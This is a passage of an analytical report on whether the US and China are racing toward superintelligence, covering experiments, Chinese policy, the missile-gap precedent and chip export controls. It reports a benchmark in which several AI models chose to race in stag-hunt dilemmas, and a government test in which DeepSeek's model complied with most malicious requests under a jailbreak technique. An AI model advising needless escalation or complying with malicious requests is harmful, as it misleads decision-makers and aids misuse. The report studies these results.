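Raising the maximum risk from 10 to 60 per cent reduced Unsafe choices by about eight percentage points, but raising it further to 90 per cent made no difference. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned only the comparison between 60 and 90 per cent and added the 10 per cent group later. Participants who chose riskier gambles in a task before the race were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

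The opponent's last move was a better predictor of a player's next choice. When the race was level and a player had just chosen Safe, their odds of choosing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. In the analysis Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance, which allows for differences between pairs, the odds rose by only about a third, which could be due to chance. Players seemed to copy each other, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Copying can also support restraint, since players were more likely to switch to Safe after their opponent chose Safe. The pacing agreements in Fudenberg and Koh's model depend on the same kind of response.

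The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, the one who was ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe next, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the player was estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again if ahead.

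Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much less risk people would take without one. A setback in the experiment also hurt only the winner, whereas a disaster in the formal models hurts everyone. The participants were 28 years old on average, 44 per cent were South African, and they could earn a bonus of at most £5. They played the part of anonymous companies, so the results apply to OpenAI and Google at least as well as to the American and Chinese governments.

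### How AI models choose in the same dilemmas

Officials and executives increasingly use AI models for advice, so the models' own choices in such dilemmas may matter. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 written scenarios. GPT-5.1, itself one of the models tested, wrote the scenarios by turning each suitable risk in a catalogue of AI risks into a story with the structure of a standard game from game theory. In one story, a defence minister must decide whether to accept checkable limits on autonomous weapons while a rival faces the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate, while Claude Opus 4.5 accepted the limits.

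In 39 per cent of cases across all the scenarios, the models failed to choose the option that was best for both sides together. The table shows how often some models chose that option in the two games most relevant to an AI race.

| Model | Developer | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic (US) | 98% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta (US) | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI (US) | 59% | 31% |
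| Gemini 3 Pro | Google (US) | 9% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek (China) | 8% | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | xAI (US) | 2% | 20% |

A low score in the prisoner's dilemma is not necessarily a mistake, because racing gives a better result there whatever the rival does. Low scores in the stag hunt are more worrying, because a model that races there presumably predicts that the other side may not hold back. A leader who relied on such a model could get advice to race when both countries would have kept to an agreement.

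The developer's nationality explains little, since American models have both the highest and the lowest scores in the table. Cobben and colleagues also found that changes to the games improved the results by up to 31 per cent, and that adding a mediator worked best. Developers have since released newer models, so the individual scores are out of date. The models also cannot simply stand in for human leaders. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which compares experts with language models in a simulated Taiwan crisis, cites earlier findings that such models differ significantly from people in psychological tests.

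### Companies under pressure from each other

Companies have much more at stake than players in a game, and some have cut safety work when competition was intense. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date. The launch came one day before Google's annual developer conference. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, where they had once had several months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient. That may be partly true, but automation doesn't help much with dangers nobody has thought to test for. In both cases the pressure seems to have come mainly from other American companies.

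Anthropic's safety policy had committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. A player in a stag hunt reasons the same way after losing confidence that the others will hold back.

The argument applies to any competitor, American or Chinese, but the remedy depends on which one Anthropic means. Congress could require every American developer to pause under the same conditions, so that no company would lose ground to a domestic rival by being careful. Only an agreement with Beijing could extend that requirement to Chinese developers.

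A public promise to pause gives other companies a reason to believe that restraint is possible, even if Anthropic is right that a lone pause would achieve little directly. Withdrawing the promise makes those companies less likely to hold back.

Companies sometimes choose caution over speed. OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, and in April 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos model only to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding software flaws. These decisions show that fear of an accident or misuse can outweigh the wish to release a product. But a restricted release does less to slow a race than a training pause, because the company can keep using the model for its own research. It may also make rivals more anxious, since they cannot see how far ahead the company is.

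### Giving up regulation to beat China

Rivalry with China plays a much larger part in arguments about law. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that each month gained by moving faster adds more to national security than oversight could. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that the United States would lose to China without it. Three months earlier, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Companies have made similar arguments. OpenAI told the government in March 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

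The Regulation Sacrifice makes sense only if speed produces a lasting lead, regulation slows companies down considerably, and the lead adds more to security than the missing safeguards take away. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* disputes all three assumptions.

It points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. A country that abolishes safeguards to stay ahead could therefore lose its lead anyway and still lack the safeguards. Supporters of speed can use the same figures to argue that the United States must not delay, but that argument works only if the race ends soon enough for a lead of a few months to matter.

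The article argues that clear regulation reduces uncertainty and can encourage innovation. Much of the research behind this claim concerns environmental law, which studies have generally found to have small effects on competitiveness. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a government that expects the first superintelligence to decide everything will not accept even a short delay. Still, many rules, such as a duty to report accidents, would take little of a developer's time.

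The third dispute is about what makes a country secure. The article predicts that deregulation will leave the United States more exposed to cyberattacks and AI-generated misinformation in the near term, and later to biological weapons and AI that nobody can control. Several of these dangers would come from American models as well as Chinese ones, and a lead over China does not protect anyone from a domestic company's mistake. Export controls or better security at laboratories could protect a lead without removing safety regulations, so competing with China does not require deregulation.

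It is hard to tell how much fear of China drives this policy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that companies and politicians use the rivalry strategically, because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want a simple story. American developers would benefit from lighter regulation even if China had no AI industry, so their warnings about China are poor evidence of their motives. Appeals to the rivalry also do not always persuade lawmakers. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state regulation from the bill, even though both parties wanted to stay ahead of China.

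## Whether China is racing for superintelligence

The public evidence is mixed on whether China is racing for superintelligence, though American arguments about beating China usually assume that it is. Several Chinese companies have said they want to build AGI or superintelligence, while the government has focused mostly on spreading AI through the economy. It is harder to tell what Beijing would do if it had as many advanced chips as the United States, or if it came to believe that superintelligence was close.

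### The government's goals

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to that year. But the plan's goal is less specific than reaching superintelligence first, and later policy has focused on using AI. The AI Plus initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, aims to spread AI across industries. The State Council's 2025 guidelines call for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Transformer points out that the initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that its most urgent purposes are to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems.

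The five-year plan of March 2026 does promise to "explore development paths" for AGI, which commits the state to very little. The promise may also be weaker in Chinese, where the usual term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose AI". The National Development and Reform Commission, the top economic planning body, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Those inventions shifted the balance of power between countries, but none gave permanent dominance to whoever had it first. A government that sees AI this way expects only a small advantage from winning, so according to the formal models it should find restraint easier. But it could also be less afraid of losing control of a superintelligence, and so less interested in a treaty to prevent one from being built.

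Kyle Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, testified to Congress that achieving AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke had reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 article for The Wire China. They argued that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods probably could not reach it. They also saw no sign of a Chinese crash programme like the Manhattan Project. The publication Transformer adds that the state has made no concerted move to gather the country's compute in one place, which a serious government effort to build AGI would require.

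Evidence about compute is stronger than evidence from policy documents, because a government can leave a secret programme out of a published plan but would struggle to hide the chips and electricity the programme needs. Advisers' opinions can also change quickly, and those who thought AGI was remote in 2025 may not think so now.

Some analysts conclude that China is competing for adoption rather than superintelligence. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, draws on 35 years in the technology business in China to argue that Washington is preparing for an arms race while China competes to have the most people build on its technology. ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has more than 100 million daily users, users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models over 700 million times, and China accounts for 54 per cent of the world's industrial robot installations. These figures show that China is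 good at adoption, but it could still be trying to build the most advanced models, since a company can sell today's model while training a much more powerful one.

Graylin also compares the rivalry to a stag hunt, in which a hunter who goes after the stag alone catches nothing. In Graylin's version, the United States is hunting the stag, superintelligence, alone while China collects hares, which are practical applications. The analogy fails because nobody has shown that it takes two countries to build superintelligence. If one country can do it alone, China is taking the risk by focusing on applications.

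*China and the US are Running a Different AI Race*, from the newsletter aiproem, attributes the Chinese approach more to market conditions than to state strategy. Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips and much less venture capital. In the first half of 2025, American investors put $100 billion into AI, while Chinese start-ups in all sectors raised barely $11 billion. Chinese AI companies therefore need customers soon and look for profit in applications, which is one reason many of them release their models' weights. If scarcity explains their behaviour, that behaviour is weak evidence of their ambitions, and more money or better chips could change what they do.

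### What the companies want and who pays for it

The clearest Chinese statement about superintelligence comes from Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a three-stage roadmap to it at the company's annual cloud conference in September 2025. TechNode's *Alibaba pitches Qwen as Android of the AI era* (2025) summarises the stages as general intelligence, then autonomous action, then systems that improve themselves. At the same event, Alibaba (2025) announced that it would spend more on AI infrastructure than the 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) it had already committed over three years. It expects its data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022.

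The third stage could turn a small lead into a large one, so Alibaba's stated goal is much the same as that of the leading American companies. Wu also predicted that only five or six cloud platforms would dominate the world market and that Alibaba would be among them. He was describing a market with several winners rather than a contest for world domination, and his speech to cloud customers was partly advertising.

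DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI and that its main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, has also described AGI as his company's purpose. Neither statement shows that the Chinese government shares this goal, and Graylin observes that neither it nor the US government knew much about DeepSeek's work before the company became famous in January 2025.

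Chinese companies have spent far less on these ambitions than American ones. Alibaba's original commitment is about $18 billion a year, while Graylin puts American technology companies' commitments at over $800 billion a year. Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer that says it is pursuing AGI, had raised about $2 billion in total by early 2026, compared with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI. These gaps make a Chinese victory less likely, but China could still be racing even if it is behind.

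Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies security and emerging technology, offer the main challenge to the view that China only wants useful applications. They agree that China is ahead in spreading AI through society but argue that it is also pursuing AGI, with state support and by several routes. Besides large language models, these include AI modelled on the brain, systems that connect computers to brains, and "embodied" AI that learns by acting in the physical world, which several leading Chinese scientists consider the most promising route. On this view, a factory robot programme can serve both industrial policy and AGI research, and counting only language models and data centres would miss part of the AGI effort.

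This is a good reason not to treat adoption and AGI as alternatives. But a state can fund several long-term research programmes without racing, and one trying to reach AGI quickly would be unlikely to spread its money over several unproven approaches.

State funding for compute can be read in the same two ways. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites the Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) for the AI industry. The state-owned bank planned to provide the money over five years to companies throughout the supply chain, which looks more like industrial policy than a single project. Beijing is also pushing for homegrown chips. In September 2026 Alibaba said it had built the most powerful AI chip in China, and Chan Ho-Him (2026), in *Alibaba says it built the 'most powerful AI chip in China'*, connects this push to American restrictions on chip exports.

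Beijing has even slowed its own companies down. After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, the Chinese government required companies to get approval before buying them. According to Graylin, remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested that Nvidia had still sold none. Beijing would be unlikely to turn good chips away if it expected AGI to settle the contest within a year or two, but it might do so to protect its own chipmakers if it expected the contest to last decades.

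China's armed forces want AI. China's 2019 defence white paper described war as evolving towards "intelligentised" warfare, and Reuters reported in 2025 that military procurement documents mentioned DeepSeek's models. But drones, targeting and planning software do not require superintelligence, and armed forces adopt new models slowly. Graylin notes that American accreditation for national security use can take over 12 months, and cites reports that the United States planned its 2026 operations against Iran with a model that was 20 months old. Chinese agencies face fewer such delays, so China could gain a military advantage without ever having the best model. Washington would have reason to worry about that, but it would not be a good reason to race for superintelligence.

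All this evidence is consistent with Chinese companies wanting AGI and their government wanting strength in AI generally. Choyleva (2026), in *China is betting on spreading AI*, likewise argues that China can pursue frontier AI while deploying it widely. This difference in goals might not last. Chinese companies compete fiercely with each other, but Graylin accepts that the state can direct them when it sees a critical national interest. If Beijing decided that AGI was one, it could combine their efforts into a national project.

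### Safety rules and safety practice

China has added rules for AI developers, whereas a government determined to win at any cost would presumably remove rules that slowed them down. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public generative AI services capable of influencing opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the internet regulator. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata.

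Graylin uses these controls to rebut American companies' claim that China would never slow down for regulation. They do rebut that general claim, but they do less about catastrophic risk than one might expect from so many rules. Many of them concern what a chatbot may tell the public, including on politically sensitive subjects. The 2023 rules also exempt research that a company does not offer to the public, so a laboratory could train a dangerous system and use it internally without triggering those rules.

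China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to remain under human control at all times. A Communist Party resolution in 2024 proposed an AI security oversight system, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented an action plan that stressed keeping AI safe, reliable and controllable. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, in The Wire China, also point to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which leading experts launched with government support in February 2025 as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

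Two frameworks put some of this language into technical terms. Version 2.0 of the government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, lists loss of human control among the risks of advanced AI. In July 2025, the state-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a separate framework for frontier models. It sets red lines that a model must not cross, and yellow lines that call for stronger safeguards, in areas such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Both frameworks are voluntary, so they are better evidence of Chinese experts' concerns than of companies' practices.

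Outside assessments suggest that Chinese companies had weaker safety practices at the start of 2026 than the most careful American ones. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, gave DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu grades in the D range, while Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+. Two other American companies, Meta and xAI, were also in the D range. The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, so a laboratory that tests its models privately may score no better than one that doesn't test them.

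Direct tests avoid that problem. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. The centre has an interest in making American models look good, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. A company might neglect safeguards because it is racing, but it might also do so because it is short of staff and money. The cause matters less to the United States than the effect, because a rival that takes few precautions is dangerous even if it isn't racing.

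### The argument that the race is a self-fulfilling story

In a book chapter that Rendall and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh describes the idea of a Chinese race to superintelligence as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He calls it a dangerous fiction because it could become self-fulfilling.

A Transformer article, based on a paper written with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, gives examples of companies that benefited from talk of a race with China. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that California's SB 1047, a bill to require safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". The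 former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in a widely read essay that the free world's survival depended on winning the race, then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

A commercial motive is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. Some people who feared a Chinese lead had no obvious financial stake, and several worked on catastrophic risk. The evidence of Chinese companies' ambitions has also grown since 2017, when Altman described a Chinese Manhattan Project that seems to have been imaginary. Alibaba, for example, now has a roadmap to superintelligence.

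The story of a race could produce one in several ways. American officials justified restrictions on chips partly by the need to reach AGI first, and those restrictions gave Beijing a strong reason to develop its own chips. Talk of victory also weakens the position of people in China who favor caution. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai when Washington released its AI Action Plan in July 2025. One Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for anyone in China to argue for safety guardrails. In Washington, conservatives attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for discussing international regulation alongside two Chinese scientists.

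So far, the evidence that American policy influences China is strongest for chips. China has responded by seeking independence in computing, which would make it easier for China to race later. Nobody has shown that American policy also led China to adopt superintelligence as a goal. Alibaba announced its roadmap two months after the AI Action Plan, but it may simply have wanted to sound as ambitious as its American competitors.

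### The missile gap

In January 2025 Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said people were calling DeepSeek's new model AI's "Sputnik moment". Liu and Widder (2026) use the comparison in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* to ask how real the race is. The comparison is apt because the alarm over Sputnik helped persuade Americans of a Soviet lead that did not exist.

The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed that Soviet rockets could reach orbit and might therefore carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. American intelligence agencies had very few photographs of Soviet territory, so they had to guess how many intercontinental missiles would follow. Their national estimates changed as follows.

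| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | 100 in 1960, and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers at the time |

The Soviet Union actually had 4. Its first intercontinental missile was huge, expensive and slow to fuel, so its leaders built only a few and waited for a better design. The 1958 forecast was based on what Soviet factories could produce, but many Americans thought it showed what Soviet leaders had decided to produce. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this mistake by boasting about his missiles. The US Air Force, which stood to receive most of the American missiles, tended to make the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy made much lower ones. Photographs from the first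 spy satellites began to arrive in August 1960 and eventually settled the question.

By then the supposed gap had become an issue in the presidential election. John F. Kennedy campaigned on it, won, and in early 1961 accelerated the missile programmes. The corrected estimate that September did not reverse the build-up. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and 656 Polaris missiles on submarines. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. Pressure from Congress and the armed forces also contributed to the expansion.

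The Soviet Union reacted in turn. In October 1961 the Pentagon announced that America was far ahead, and a year later Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up the difference. The Soviet Union then quickly built intercontinental missiles, and by about 1970 it had more than the United States.

This precedent shows how an error about numbers can lead to a real race. It differs from the dispute about China, which is partly about aims, because Soviet leaders undoubtedly wanted intercontinental missiles. The Manhattan Project is a closer parallel in this respect. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German atomic bomb, but by the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project for that reason. Even a clear correction may come too late to stop a programme that already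 has its own staff, budget and purpose.

### Signs of a mistaken belief today

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that an American government project could take risks that make catastrophe more likely if it wrongly believed it was in a race. It says Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI before. It recommends estimating the energy use of Chinese data centres from power grid data, monitoring chip smuggling, and keeping lists of the most important organisations and researchers.

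The strongest sign would be how China uses its best chips. A state-led race is probably under way if the government moves them into one or two closely guarded laboratories, and probably not if they remain spread among competing companies that use them mainly to serve customers. Secrecy would be another sign, but Rendall and colleagues do not yet see the level that marked the nuclear arms race, and many Chinese companies still publish their methods. However, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. That could be a first step towards a closed programme or an ordinary precaution against losing staff and secrets.

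None of these signs can prove that Beijing has no secret plan. Better algorithms are harder to observe than missile silos, and a small group could make an important advance with little new equipment. American officials may therefore have to act without knowing China's intentions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs for the stag hunt show how a wrong guess could hurt both countries. Suppose that China has no intention of racing, but Washington puts the chance of Chinese restraint at only 20 per cent, below the one-in-three threshold for holding back. The United States then races, and once China sees this, it races too, because doing so raises its payoff from 0 to 1. Both countries end up with 1 instead of the 5 they could have had, and American officials can cite the Chinese programme as proof that they were right, even though China was responding to them.

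Supporters of racing can answer that holding back while China raced in secret would be a worse mistake, because the United States might lose permanently, whereas an unnecessary race might only waste money. But an unnecessary race would also increase the risk of losing control of AI. Uncertainty about China is a better argument for measures that help whether or not Beijing is racing, such as gathering more intelligence on Chinese compute and better protecting American laboratories against theft.

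## American chip controls and the case for a longer lead

Supporters of racing argue that because nobody can be sure what China intends, the United States should get so far ahead that China's intentions matter less. Chip export controls are the main policy built on this view. They have made advanced chips scarcer in China, but Chinese companies still get access to many through smuggling or by renting them overseas. The policy also doesn't require American companies to use a longer lead to work on safety.

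### Why a long lead might be safer

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of the case in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicts that superintelligence will bring a decisive military advantage and that the period around its arrival will be volatile. He argues that a country would have a reasonable margin to get safety right if it were one or two years ahead at that point, but not if it were only one or two months ahead. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a longer lead also increases safety if hostility stays the same. Aschenbrenner also believes that researchers could solve alignment within months. A lead of a year or two would be much less useful if they needed ten years.

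On this view, a pause by the United States alone would let China build superintelligence first rather than prevent it from being built. China has fewer checks on its rulers, and so far its AI companies have had weaker safety practices. Americans would face much the same risk of an accident and would lose their influence over how anyone used the technology.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed what he calls an entente. *The Hopium Wars*, which attacks the idea, quotes his description of a coalition of democracies that gains a clear, if temporary, advantage in powerful AI, partly by securing its supply chain. The coalition would then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. Anthropic sells frontier models, so it would profit from weaker Chinese competitors, but its *2028 AI leadership* also argues that tighter chip controls and action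 against distillation would avoid a "destabilizing neck-and-neck race". It contrasts a future in which democracies have a commanding lead by 2028 with one in which the Chinese Communist Party is close to the frontier.

The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, takes a similar position. AEI's *Our AI race with China* presents Dmitri Alperovitch's April 2026 advice to a House committee as good news. Alperovitch, of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, compared selling advanced chips to China with selling rockets to the Soviets during the space race.

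Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind the case for racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it gives a decisive advantage, that national security depends on who gets that advantage, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. Supporters add that AGI could cure diseases and raise incomes, so delay would postpone those benefits. These premises lead to two priorities, avoiding a slowdown at home and slowing the competition, and chip controls serve the second.

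### From the first controls to the H200

Chips are an attractive target for export controls because they are physical objects that few companies can make. Most of those companies rely on American technology, which lets Washington apply its rules to chips made abroad. Alperovitch calls compute the most important input to winning the AI race, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*.

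On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them. The limits covered chips that combined high processing speed with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made versions for China with slower connections. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the rules to those versions a year later. From November 2023 exporters also needed a licence to supply restricted chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated.

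In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with different terms for different groups of countries. It would also have restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations, according to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. Companies and allied governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. That left doubt about whether foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences. The Commerce Department did not confirm that they did until 31 May 2026, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026).

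Policy on direct sales to China changed direction several times. The rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. The 2023 rule generally required a licence for data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Nvidia designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400, to stay below that limit. In April 2025 the Trump administration required licences for the H20 as well, which cost Nvidia $5.5 billion. By August it had agreed to allow sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

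In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which scores about 15,800, if the government received 25 per cent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse licences for such chips. They would now judge applications for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips case by case, provided that the chip was already on sale in the United States and the exporter met further conditions.

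Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, said of the H200 decision, "We are literally handing away our advantage." But few H200s seem to have reached China. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that about 40,000 had entered the mainland by November 2026. That is less than 5 per cent of the more than 879,000 AI chips that American officials have approved for China, according to a headline in EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), although the approvals may include other chips. Chinese companies need Beijing's permission to buy H200s, so the Chinese government may be limiting these sales more than the American government is.

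### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips they could not buy, because the US controls covered exports of hardware. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, could rent computing power to a Chinese company without exporting any chips to China. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that the Commerce Department began to map these arrangements in August, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to them.

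The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of this gap. It calls the chips "advanced SI semiconductors" because the administration now calls all AI "super intelligence". According to its text, the rule took effect on 19 November, the day it was published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, confirms this. Press reports disagree about the date. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story carried on 16 November, reported that the rule took effect immediately.

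An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows the data centre will provide significant compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the American list of countries under an arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 countries in Group D:5, including China, Iran and North Korea.

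"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H200s, at one data centre or across several that share work through digital links. That many chips would take about ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the training threshold in the old diffusion rule, if they ran constantly at 40 per cent of their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic. A Chinese company therefore could not train a frontier model at a single site within the limit, though it could run smaller models or rent from several unconnected sites.

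The rule also requires a licence for any export of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the Commerce Department sees a high risk that chips will be diverted from those countries. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt there if the exporter reports the sale. Data centres that served Chinese customers before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions.

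Two gaps remain. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social media show their users, so a Chinese company might rent chips for that purpose and then use them for something else. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies can still build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad. In November a group of senators asked the Commerce Department to deal with Chinese companies' American subsidiaries.

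Suppliers reacted quickly. *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia told Dell, Supermicro and other server makers to suspend deliveries to the four Southeast Asian countries. Nanos and colleagues report that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and that banks have put related loans on hold. Nvidia had already begun to limit rentals. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) describes a quota that requires 51 per cent of its cloud partners' business to be non-Chinese.

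The rule may not last in this form, because the administration is divided. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it, although the Commerce Department is responsible for chip exports. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had accused Commerce of acting too late against Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and the rule came out days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. A lead that depends on chip controls is less secure if a president may trade them away. Congress could make the controls more permanent. The House has passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, and senators have proposed that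 Congress review chip licences and that the Commerce Department track chips after sale.

### How much compute China has

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States hosted about 75 per cent of the computing performance in its sample of the world's AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. The estimate is old and incomplete. It also counts chips by location, so China's share excludes those that Alibaba rents in Malaysia.

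Grunewald thinks that smuggled and remotely used chips make up almost half of China's AI compute. Megaspeed may be an example of both. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, more than three times as many as mainland China has received under the H200 licences. It rented many of these chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

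Trade statistics suggest that smuggling goes well beyond one company. China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports sending to China. Nanos and colleagues explain that Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so a server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. Many of these servers are ordinary ones that anyone may export. But those that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, a price only AI servers reach. Nanos and colleagues, whose firm SemiAnalysis sells data on the chip industry, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly a million chips.

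Researchers have found traces of Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips in Chinese models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). The traces show that Chinese developers have used the chips, but not where they used them, since a company could have rented them legally abroad.

China's own production is smaller. An American export official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, could produce at most 200,000 that year. By comparison, Grunewald cites a report that one businesswoman helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. Chinese output has probably grown since 2025, and Alibaba now makes a powerful chip. But China's heavy use of smuggled and rented Nvidia hardware suggests that domestic chips do not yet meet demand.

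Chinese developers have partly made up for scarce chips with more efficient training. DeepSeek trained its breakthrough model on about 2,000 of the scaled-back chips Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rules. But American companies can apply the same published methods on far more hardware, so efficiency narrows the gap permanently only if extra compute matters less and less.

### Have the controls kept the lead?

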